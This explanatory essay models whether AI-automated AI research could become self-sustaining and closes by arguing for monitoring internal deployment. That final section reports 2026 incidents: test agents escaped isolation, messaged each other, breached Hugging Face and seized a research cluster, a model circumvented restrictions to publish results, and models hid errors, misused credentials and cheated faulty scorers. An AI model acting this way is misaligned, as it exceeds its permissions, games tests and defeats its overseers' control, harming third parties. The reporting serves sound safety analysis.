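In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees across its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview, compared with having no AI models, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. It also cites METR research showing that software developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

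METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of the survey's sample size, the wording and coarseness of its questions, and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI research is fully automated.

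OpenAI asked its question differently, and I think the answers are easier to use.

 It asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If losing 40% of the team is just an acceptable price, the remaining 60% with agents must get about as much done as the whole team without them. Each person's work is then worth

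1 / 0.6 ≈ 1.7

times as much with agents as without. This is far below Anthropic's factor of four. The OpenAI respondents may have assumed that they would keep older AI tools, which would lower the answer, and people may also dislike the idea of trading away their colleagues. In a smaller poll, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said they would rather work with the company's latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024.

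### From more code to faster progress

By Amdahl's law, the time spent on other work limits how much a research project can gain from faster coding alone. How much the extra code helps depends on how well it can make up for shortages of the other things research needs.

At one extreme, every project needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work. If researchers split their time evenly between the two, even instant coding would only double the number of projects they finish and the amount of code they produce. Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, discusses this limit in a post about Anthropic's figures. An eightfold increase in code would then require the other work to have taken at most an eighth of people's time. That seems too low for research, so people are probably using more code per project, for things like extra tests, tools and variants that used to be too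 much trouble.

The value of that additional code depends on its elasticity, the percentage by which research output rises when the amount of code rises by 1% and all else stays the same. With a constant elasticity *a*, eight times as much code multiplies research output by 8ᵃ. AI progress also depends on computing power for experiments, so a second elasticity relates research output to the pace of progress. The table uses 0.5 for this elasticity, meaning that a 1% increase in research output raises the pace of progress by 0.5%. Nobody has measured either elasticity well, so the numbers are only an illustration.

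| Elasticity of research output to code | Research output with 8 times the code | Pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| 0.3 | 1.9 times | 1.4 times |
| 0.5 | 2.8 times | 1.7 times |

Even in the most generous row, eight times as much code yields less than twice the progress. The real elasticity probably also falls as the amount of code grows, since people write the most useful code first. One commenter on Kwa's post wrote that when code is easier to produce, a team can test more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

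According to OpenAI's records, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached an all-time high in August 2026. The company's computing power had also grown a lot, so agents can't be the only cause. Agents do seem to have removed the delay in getting help with research infrastructure. Several teams that held office hours for this reported falling attendance, and one stopped holding them. OpenAI expects researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

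Anthropic reasonably counters that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If agents can do that work, each researcher can direct much more of it, even if agents never become good at choosing problems. This argument is strongest for tasks where a bad choice wastes few resources. It is weaker when each attempt needs a large training run, because a company can then afford only a few attempts and has to choose them well. Anthropic also says that its staff now produce far more ideas, tools and projects than it can pursue.

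### Whether AI is improving faster

The most direct evidence is how fast new models improve. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. METR used it in its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's main finding was that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the acceleration.

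If the pace of progress doubles, AI may have caused only part of the increase, with the rest coming from other causes such as more computing power and more staff. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for more than half of the increase, the pace without AI would have been between 1 and 1.5. AI would therefore have multiplied progress by between 1.3 and 2. METR saw internal evidence that it couldn't publish, so outsiders can't check how it divided the credit.

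Estimates like this are sensitive to the choice of starting point. Anthropic fitted its own ECI trend after Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026. When the company let the trend change at the release of Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. When the change came one model later, at Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.3. With so few models after the change, a single strong release can determine the slope.

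OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller acceleration. On its internal version of the index, frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI's estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is only 17% higher. This comparison probably understates any acceleration, because Epoch AI's period also includes the recent months. Still, the figures don't appear to show a general doubling in the rate of progress. Anthropic may have sped up more than its competitors, or had one unusually good model.

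Better data would help more than better analysis of the data that companies have released. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds the existing evidence insufficient to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and notes that almost all of it comes from patchy, voluntary releases. Two of the researchers behind Cunningham and colleagues' paper say in a note for METR that companies have published a lot of useful data in the past six months but could release much more. In the paper, Cunningham and colleagues ask for data on how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the companies, how research spending is divided between people and different uses of compute, and what share of technical advances AI produced.

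We would learn the most about the loop from the last of these. A company could list the changes that went into a new model, measure how much each one improved it, and record who or what proposed the change and who carried it out. OpenAI's interviews about GPT-6.2 Astra are a small start, but they cover only the ideas that researchers happened to name and don't measure how much each idea improved the model.

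## When the loop would speed itself up

Progress in AI would keep accelerating only if each improvement sped up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next one. If agents made every researcher twice as productive and then got no better, progress would be faster but wouldn't keep accelerating.

Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration, since it needs no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or compute. They use "intelligence explosion" only for the mathematical extreme in which capabilities reach infinity in a finite time. Chan and colleagues use the term for an acceleration that could actually happen, one that compresses years of progress into months or less. Their kind of explosion needs self-sustaining acceleration, but self-sustaining acceleration can be too slow or too short to become an explosion.

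### How research effort becomes progress

Cunningham and colleagues start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technology in general:

Ȧ = *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ is how fast it rises, and *L* is the number of researchers. The exponent λ determines how much extra researchers help. It is normally at most 1, because people duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β determines how quickly ideas get harder to find.

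Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

Ȧ/*A* = *L*^λ / *A*^β

If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers doesn't change, doubling *A* divides the growth rate by 2^0.5, or about 1.41, so the next doubling takes about 41% longer. Industries from farming to semiconductors have followed this pattern and needed more and more research to keep progress steady.

In steady growth, the return to research, *r*, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. In Jones's equation, it equals λ/β. If research effort doubles every year while efficiency quadruples, *r* is 2. *r* is useful because researchers can estimate it from the two growth rates without knowing λ or β separately.

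### Adding AI to the research effort

Cunningham and colleagues replace *L* with total research effort, *R*, which combines human researchers, AI agents and compute for experiments. They then add two links, each with its own elasticity. Higher algorithmic efficiency makes AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort.

Suppose a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 2% (an elasticity of 2), and each 1% of capability raises research effort by 0.3%. Effort then rises by 0.6%. To keep progress from slowing, effort has to rise by 1/*r* per cent for every 1% gain in efficiency. Acceleration therefore sustains itself if

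*r* × (elasticity of effort to capability) × (elasticity of capability to efficiency) > 1

When *r* is 1, the product in the example is 0.6, so the effort that AI adds offsets 60% of the growing difficulty. People and extra compute have to offset the rest.

A loop below the threshold can still speed progress up a lot. If outside inputs alone would produce steady growth at a rate *g*, a loop with strength *s* (the product above) raises it to

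*g* / (1 − *s*)

because every gain returns a fraction *s* of itself, which returns a fraction again. A strength of 0.5 doubles the pace, and a strength of 0.8 multiplies it by five. METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before therefore doesn't mean that the company has crossed the threshold.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds a similar threshold with a different model. The model has a reproduction number like the one for an epidemic. If this number exceeds 1, small gains in AI grow from one development cycle to the next. In his basic model, adding staff or compute speeds up progress but doesn't change the number. A company could cross the threshold before anyone noticed, because the acceleration is very slow at first.

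### How close the loop is to the threshold

To put numbers into the condition, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and treat each point as multiplying capability by *e*, about 2.7. In Epoch AI's data, doubling a model's training compute raises its score by about 4.5 points, which corresponds to an elasticity of 6.5. They assume that better algorithms raise capability in the same way as more compute. For the return to research, they use estimates that efficiency triples each year and assume that research effort triples too, so *r* is 1.

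That leaves the elasticity of effort to capability, *x*, for which there is almost no direct evidence. Acceleration would sustain itself if

1 × *x* × 6.5 > 1

or *x* > 0.15. Each extra ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching models made its research 15% more productive.

For comparison, Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that Anthropic released alongside Claude Code in February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI gave researchers little or no help at that time and use the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff later reported. This gives

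ln(4) / 16 ≈ 0.09

or about 9% per point, and a loop strength of about 0.56. To reach the threshold over those 16 points, research effort would have had to rise about twelvefold instead of fourfold.

The fourfold gain is probably too high, for the reasons given in the staff survey. Research depends on experiments as well as people's work, so total effort rises by less than people's productivity. Correcting for both errors would put the loop further below the threshold.

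A separate calculation in the same paper also gives a lower figure. It treats a better model as equivalent to extra copies of the old one, and earlier research implies that a gain of one ECI point is worth 15% to 30% more inference compute. Total research effort rises by this percentage multiplied by the share of the research budget spent on running agents. To reach the threshold, a company would have to spend half its research budget on agents if the percentage is 30%, and all of it if the percentage is 15%. Companies don't publish this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with spending on staff and experiments. The 15% to 30% estimate dates from 2023, though, and the trade-off between better models and more copies may have changed.

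But the threshold is uncertain. The estimates of yearly progress that Cunningham and colleagues collect differ enough to reverse the conclusion. The table keeps the assumption that research effort triples each year.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Extra effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (initial training, small models) | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (initial training, largest models) | 0.8 | 18% |
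| 3-fold (initial training) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of development) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all stages of development) | 2.1 | 7% |

In the last row, a gain of 9% per point would be enough. Research effort may be growing much faster than threefold a year. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort grew tenfold a year while efficiency tripled, the gain needed would be 32% per point.

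The 9% is also an average over a period in which agents improved greatly. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight of the 16 points, each of those points added 17%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough but is getting stronger. In a note for METR, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The estimate is good enough to reject the idea that any use of AI in research must cause an explosion, but not to show how far below the threshold the loop is.

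### If AI did all the research

Full automation makes the condition simpler. With a fixed stock of compute, an algorithm that halves the cost of running a model lets a company run twice as many AI researchers. Research labour then grows in proportion to *A*, and Jones's equation becomes

Ȧ/*A* = constant × *A*^(λ−β)

Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, that is, if *r* > 1. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If β is 0.5, this factor is 0.84 when *r* is 1.5 and 1.11 when *r* is 0.7. The table shows how quickly the two cases diverge, starting from Chan and colleagues' estimate that efficiency now doubles about every 4.5 months.

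| | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Fifth doubling | 6.8 months | 4.5 months | 2.3 months |
| Tenth doubling | 11.5 months | 4.5 months | 0.9 months |
| All ten together | 75 months | 45 months | 23 months |

Ten doublings make AI about 1,000 times as efficient. If *r* is 0.7, they take more than six years even with AI doing all the research, so Good was wrong to think an explosion would unquestionably follow.

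In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill estimated *r* from the history of three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, which favours acceleration. But Chan and colleagues quote 90% intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and the first two include values below 1.

Chan and colleagues average these results and calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about 17 months. Their average λ of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, which conflicts with the usual view that researchers get in each other's way. If λ were 1 and *r* stayed the same, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on *r*, but how quickly that happens also depends on λ and β.

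Ho and Whitfill say the data and assumptions in this debate are less reliable than most people realise. They measured research labour by counting people who had published papers in a subfield, which misses useful work in neighbouring fields. Their data also come from years when compute was growing rapidly, so they may have attributed to algorithms some gains that came from more compute, which would make their estimate of *r* too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after initial training, which could make them too low.

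The model also assumes that more efficient training is as good as more researchers. This is nearly true by definition for more efficient inference, because the same machines can run more agents. More efficient training instead produces a more capable model, and nobody knows how many extra researchers that is worth. Existing estimates of *r* for AI research use training efficiency, which fits the model less well than inference efficiency.

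Full automation would also suddenly increase the number of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, and that an agent uses about 500,000 to do a day of human research. At that rate, OpenAI could run enough agents to do the work of 20 million human researchers, with a tenfold margin either way, if expert-level agents cost no more to run than today's.

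A thousandfold increase in researchers would make progress 11 times as fast if λ is 0.35 and 178 times as fast if it is 0.75. These numbers are hard to believe, because economists have tested such models only on growth of a few per cent a year. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* objects that a lot of research can't run in parallel. An agent that needs the result of one experiment to design the next has to wait, however many other agents are available. Even a large jump would be a one-off gain, and progress would slow afterwards if *r* were below 1.

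### What could hold the loop back

Experiments are probably the most important limit, because better agents don't automatically bring more machines to test their ideas on. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. A higher σ means easier replacement, and at zero the two inputs are needed in fixed proportions, like drivers and taxis.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu estimated σ for labour and compute in AI research from changes in their relative prices. In their baseline model the two were strong substitutes, so agents could largely make up for a shortage of compute. When they assumed that experiments have to grow with the largest training runs, σ fell to about zero, which means smarter agents alone would hardly speed up research. Both results come from the same data, which can't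 be used to test the assumption about experiment size.

Small differences in σ matter a great deal. Suppose labour and compute start with equal weight, compute is fixed and the supply of AI researchers is unlimited. In a standard formula for combining two inputs, the most that research effort can rise is

2^(σ / (1 − σ))

when σ is below 1. That is about 32-fold if σ is 0.83, fourfold if it is 0.67 and twofold if it is 0.5. The forum post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives a similar ceiling of about 30-fold for the first case. A 30-fold speed-up with a ceiling would still be an intelligence explosion in Chan and colleagues' sense, but a twofold one wouldn't.

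More efficient algorithms may not remove this limit. If a company can trust only experiments as large as its final training runs, each experiment uses as much compute as a final run, however efficient the algorithm is. With OpenAI's 2024 compute split of 90% for experiments and 10% for final runs, a company could run nine full-scale experiments for each final run.

Most experiments are much smaller than that, and researchers already predict the behaviour of large models from small ones. Agents might find ways to do this more reliably. Some improvements can be tested without a training run. For example, a program can time a faster kernel directly. History is also evidence against a very low σ, because the ratio of compute to researchers has changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit. This evidence is weaker if the scarce input is experiments near the frontier, since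 companies have never been able to run many of those.

A related problem is that some of the best algorithms work well only with a lot of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older network design. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of accuracy in predicting text, and only a twenty-ninth to reach a higher level.

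If much past progress was like this, it could stall without larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where *T* is training compute and min means the smaller of the two. If *A* and *T* are both 100, capability is 10,000. Doubling *A* changes nothing, because the company lacks the compute to take advantage of it. Doubling *T* as well raises capability to 40,000. Jones's equation would count this as progress from better algorithms, yet fixed compute would have prevented all of it.

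Josephson (2025) adds in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that such algorithms are hard to discover. He writes that his team at the University of Chicago found that the improvements that help most at large scale are roughly the ones that take the most compute to find and validate.

Cunningham and colleagues reply that companies may have found algorithms for large training runs because they expected more compute every year. With fixed compute, companies would have reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do. Nobody knows how many such algorithms there are, and the historical value of *r* can't settle the question because it comes from a period when companies had little reason to look for them.

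Data could be a tighter limit than either labour or compute. The researcher Beren Millidge has argued that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Filtering poor text out of a training set helps only once. The practice tasks described earlier are more promising for AI research, because agents can keep writing new ones.

Long training runs slow the loop, even if they don't stop it, because a gain can't help with the next round of research until it is in a working AI model. In Burtsev's model, with a reproduction number of 1.5, a small gain can grow by at most 50% per development cycle, however fast the research within each cycle becomes. With a three-month cycle, the gain would take at least five months to double.

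Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* replies that algorithmic improvements can also shorten training runs and experiments. A training run that needs half the compute could finish in half the time. But companies have usually used efficiency gains to train better models instead of finishing sooner. They would have to give up some capability in each generation to get the next one earlier. Improving an existing model through post-training would avoid some of the wait.

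Tasks that only people can do are the remaining limit. By Amdahl's law, research can speed up at most tenfold if these tasks make up 10% of the work, and at most twentyfold if they make up 5%. The human share has to keep shrinking for the acceleration to continue. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how, as AI improves, each unit of compute does more research and the share of tasks that need a human falls. The paper leaves out shortages of compute for training or experiments, so its condition for continued acceleration is necessary in practice but not sufficient.

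*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that such bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. It is unclear whether it will, because agents have improved much less at choosing what to study than at engineering. If people still had to choose the problems, that step could hold back the whole process, even if it takes little of their time now.

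### Temporary spurts and narrow progress

The loop could cross the threshold and later fall back below it. Suppose training relies on two processes that each account for half the cost, and AI can improve only one of them. Once that process is ten times as cheap, it accounts for only 9% of the remaining cost, so the same percentage improvement in it helps less than a fifth as much. A loop strength that started at 1.2 would have fallen to about 0.2, and the acceleration would have ended long before then.

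Cunningham and colleagues expect such spurts because AI will surely be better at some parts of model training than others. It should help most where results are easy to check, as with the kernel that AlphaEvolve sped up, and least with new network designs, which a company has to test through training runs.

METR found some evidence that agents run out of easy gains. It compared how people and agents sped up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Based on interviews with contributors, human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Agents' first improvements cost less, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. The agents' curve comes from a single run, and contributors had presumably already found many of the easy gains. Still, the comparison suggests that running more copies of an agent, or running it for longer, can't replace a better agent.

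This also weakens a second loop that Cunningham and colleagues describe. Agents can make inference cheaper, which lets a company run more agents, and those agents can improve both inference and training. In principle, this loop could push AI over the threshold even if the main loop were slightly too weak, but it adds little if extra agent time soon stops producing discoveries.

AI progress could also speed up in only some areas. The loop requires AI that is good at improving algorithms, but not AI that can run a hospital or negotiate a contract. Models could improve rapidly on benchmarks of AI research, and at programming, mathematics and other work that can be checked quickly and reliably, while the rest of the economy changed much more slowly and most people hardly noticed the progress.

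Narrow progress might lead to broad progress. An agent trying to improve a benchmark score could discover a method that lets models learn from far fewer examples, which would help in almost every field. Cunningham and colleagues still think narrow acceleration is more likely than broad acceleration in the near term. That seems right, since narrow acceleration requires fewer things to go well.

### Loops through money and other companies

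So far the amount of compute has stayed fixed, but AI companies also use their revenue to buy more of it. If compute bought in this way counts as part of the loop instead of an outside input, acceleration becomes easier to sustain. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the condition is then

(research loop) + (training compute and data) + (compute for research) > 1

where the last two terms measure how strongly revenue feeds back through each kind of purchase. With made-up strengths of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, no single loop would be strong enough, but their total of 1.1 would be.

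Davidson and colleagues explore the same idea for the wider economy. Research in one sector can help another, and higher output pays for more research in all of them. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of research in other sectors made growth infinite within six years. Real growth can't become infinite, so the result is better read as a sign that modest automation elsewhere can greatly strengthen the loop in software.

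The economic loop is slower, because someone has to build the factories and data centres. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests that loops outside algorithms may take five to 20 years to have their full effect, compared with a few months for algorithms alone. It describes the case for acceleration through these loops as more robust than most people realise. These loops don't require AI to overcome a fixed limit on compute.

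A shortage of money or political opposition could still stop them. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but investors pay for much of the research, and their willingness to keep paying depends on the returns they expect. If spending on compute keeps growing faster than the economy, it will eventually become unaffordable. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

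Companies can also strengthen each other's loops. Suppose two companies in Burtsev's model each have a reproduction number of 0.6 from their own work, and each company's gains add 0.5 to the other's number through published research, shared tools or staff who change jobs. Neither company is near the threshold alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. An estimate based on one company, such as the 9% for Anthropic, could therefore miss an acceleration across the industry.

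### How steep the curve could get

In the earlier table, if *r* is 1.5, each doubling takes 16% less time than the one before. An infinite number of doublings would therefore take only 28 months in total, and efficiency would become infinite at the end of them. Mathematicians call this a singularity, and the model must stop describing reality before that point.

Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that even the approach to a singularity is less likely than such models suggest. In the equations, every tiny gain speeds up research immediately. In practice, a gain must first go through a full cycle, such as rewriting a harness or training a new model. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

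If each generation of AI takes three months, only 20 fit into five years. Capability may grow enormously with each one, but a finite number of finite gains can't make it infinite. If the first generation takes three months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into six months, and even a constant gain per generation would produce a singularity. That would require the cycle time to approach zero, which chip factories and long training runs make very unlikely.

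Ord finds it plausible that an explosion would go through several phases. Progress would first grow exponentially at the speed of human research. As AI took over and generations got shorter, the growth rate would rise. This self-sustaining acceleration would end when generations couldn't get much shorter. Growth would then settle into a new, much faster exponential and finally level off near some physical or practical limit.

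Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that, after full automation, efficiency could improve by between 6 and 16 factors of ten before reaching that limit. Effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) has recently grown about tenfold a year, so those gains would equal 6 to 16 years of progress at that pace. The range is an assumption Forethought uses in its simulation, so it rests more on judgement than on measurement.

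It would be hard to tell from early data which path AI is on. Suppose an index of AI capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. In many models, this would be the start of a singularity, but Ord shows that the growth rate can keep rising in this way forever without reaching one. An elasticity measured over a short period is some evidence about the next period, but it can't confirm that an explosion will continue or rule out a later one.

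The choice of index can also create the appearance of a singularity. METR's time horizon would become infinite if a model could complete every task of the kind METR tests, however long, without mistakes. Such a model might still learn slowly from new examples or lack original ideas. Ord therefore thinks the time horizon is probably the wrong measure for this purpose and suggests that companies report their generation times instead.

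AI progress could become dangerously fast without a singularity. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed then stayed constant, each year would bring as much progress as human researchers would make on their own in a decade.

### Where forecasters disagree

In a pilot study METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of predictions, gave 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help.

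These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because Clark's is about automation and the METR study is about speed. An AI system could build its successor alone while a shortage of compute kept progress at its present pace. The METR forecasts also predate most of the evidence from 2026, including the rapid growth in agent use at OpenAI and Anthropic, so the same people might give higher numbers today.

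A deeper disagreement is about what current progress looks like. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* predicts broad, gradual improvement, with models becoming reliable at many tasks they now do badly. Programmers would get far better tools but still work under mostly the same constraints. A reader who thinks a rapid explosion is likely replied on Interconnects that AI may automate research engineering within a few years, and that people might then need only about five more years to automate the rest of AI research, even without AI's help.

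The reply depends on engineering being most of the problem. The tests described earlier support its first step better than its second. The sceptical view is harder to reconcile with how quickly agents have moved from short coding tasks to projects that last for days.

Much of the formal work also comes from a small group. Parker Whitfill helped write the estimates of *r*, the study of compute bottlenecks and the calibration, and Tom Davidson contributed to Chan and colleagues' paper and the model of economic loops. Most of these papers share a version of Jones's equation. Their agreement that an explosion is possible is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent papers would be.

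Experiments inside AI companies could settle more than another model of the loop could. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and measuring how much progress each team makes. That is expensive, so a company could vary the amount of AI labour instead. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. If doubling the researchers alone brought almost as much progress as doubling both, a shortage of compute would be unlikely to stop the loop soon. If it brought almost no progress, millions of AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for compute.

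## The case for monitoring research as well as deployment

Monitoring an AI model at release, the obvious time to check it, means testing it before customers can use it and watching afterwards for misuse and faults. Monitoring research means tracking what AI systems do while a company trains them, tests them and uses them for its own work, including what they discover and how much of the research they carry out. Using an AI system inside the company that built it, often before or without a public release, is usually called internal deployment.

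A check at release can't undo harm that a model has already done during testing or internal use. In 2026, several AI systems caused trouble before release, and OpenAI has published the most detail about these incidents.

### Incidents in testing, internal use and training

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into computer systems. The test involved roughly 1,200 agents, according to Chan and colleagues. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and offline, but the agents found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the servers of Hugging Face, looking for answers to the test. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the agents obtained a limited amount of private data. Most of the activity came from a research model that the company never meant to release.

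OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, eight days after the breach began. Staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day, after Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack. An agent had left the first unauthorised message on 12 May, 68 days before the alert. One internal team noticed messages and forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July didn't understand what the messages meant. Their repairs happened to erase the messages, testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents were communicating and online again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

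OpenAI asked METR and another outside group, Redwood Research, to investigate. However, Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the missed signs in May and June, as well as the following week, when agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

On 20 July, the day it discovered its part in the breach, OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes trouble with a different internal model, the one that had disproved Erdős's conjecture about unit distances. According to OpenAI, during limited use by staff the model did things that the company's existing tests had not revealed. In one case staff told it to post its results only on an internal channel, but the task's instructions said to publish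 them on a public website, so the model spent an hour getting around its restrictions and published them.

OpenAI paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring that follows a whole session instead of single actions, and then restored limited access. When it replayed a small set of the earlier sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor.

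On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training got online while trying to find out who wrote a blog post, although the company had given it only a stored copy of the web. The Business Times' *Another OpenAI sandbox failure lets AI agent reach internet, prompting training pause* (2026) reports that the model sent at least 20 queries to another company's chatbot. This time the monitoring worked quickly, but the run didn't stop automatically as it should have, so someone had to end it by hand.

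| Incident | Stage | Time until the alert | Time from alert to stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Testing | 8 days from the start of the breach; 68 days from the first unauthorised message | OpenAI began stopping the tests the same day |
| Paused internal model | Internal use | Not published | Not published |
| 20 September | Training | About 15 minutes | About two and a half hours |

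The improvement from eight days to 15 minutes is encouraging, though the incidents are too different to compare closely. OpenAI then looked for similar cases and found that its monitoring had underrated the severity of some, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. In some of these, an agent's failure to get the information it was seeking was taken as a sign that it had never got out.

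There are many less serious cases. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* describes unreleased models that hid errors, misused login details or moved files online. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents* gives a much larger number of incidents, but most had caused no real harm. That number includes failed attempts, and some incidents came from tests much like those in which a company deliberately provokes bad behaviour. The published record is also mostly about OpenAI, and a company that looks harder for incidents or discloses more of them will appear to have more than its competitors.

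### The strongest models work inside first

Chan and colleagues point out that the AI systems that matter most for automating AI research are used inside companies first. If a model is used internally for three months before release, a check at release comes three months late, and if the company never releases the model, the check never happens. The main model in the Hugging Face breach was in this category, and the model behind OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts was still unreleased when the manuscripts came out.

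A model can also behave very differently inside a company than it does in the released product. OpenAI reduced the safeguards for its July tests to find out what the models could do. It later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same test, and found that ChatGPT's harness and instructions could cut the rate more than 100-fold. A release test of the finished product might therefore have found almost nothing wrong.

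This result also suggests an easier remedy than monitoring, which is to use the product's safeguards internally wherever possible. That would help with everyday work such as coding, but not with tests meant to measure what a model can do without safeguards, where something is most likely to go wrong.

Research also gives agents tasks that may be impossible. Before the breach, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. These made up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of those the agents discussed in their messages. OpenAI thinks that agents with no acceptable way to give up tried increasingly risky approaches. An agent working on an open scientific problem is in much the same position, since nobody can tell it in advance whether a solution exists.

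### Access to the next model

An agent deployed for a customer can usually reach only that customer's files. An agent that does AI research may need to edit training code, start training runs and choose data, so a mistake or a misaligned goal (one its developers didn't intend) can affect other models. OpenAI's agents already start some training runs without help, and Claude writes most of Anthropic's code.

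In July the agents also gained access that nobody had given them, including control of the research cluster. OpenAI doesn't report that they tampered with the training of any model, and the agents' messages suggest they mainly wanted to pass the test. The breach is good evidence that agents can get into the systems used for AI research, but it isn't evidence that they would sabotage a successor.

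A fault can pass from one model to its successor without any sabotage. A model trained with a faulty scorer learns to exploit it, and a later model can pick up the habit by starting from the first model's weights or training on its high-scoring transcripts. The problem could grow as agents write more of the practice tasks and scorers, because one faulty scorer can reward thousands of attempts.

Something like this seems to have happened before the July breach. In a training run that contributed to the main model, OpenAI found rising rates of complex cheating and of unauthorised messages between agents. Training then reinforced the cheating, and OpenAI says this may have contributed to the model's behaviour in July. The link is uncertain because OpenAI hasn't published a comparison with a model trained without that run.

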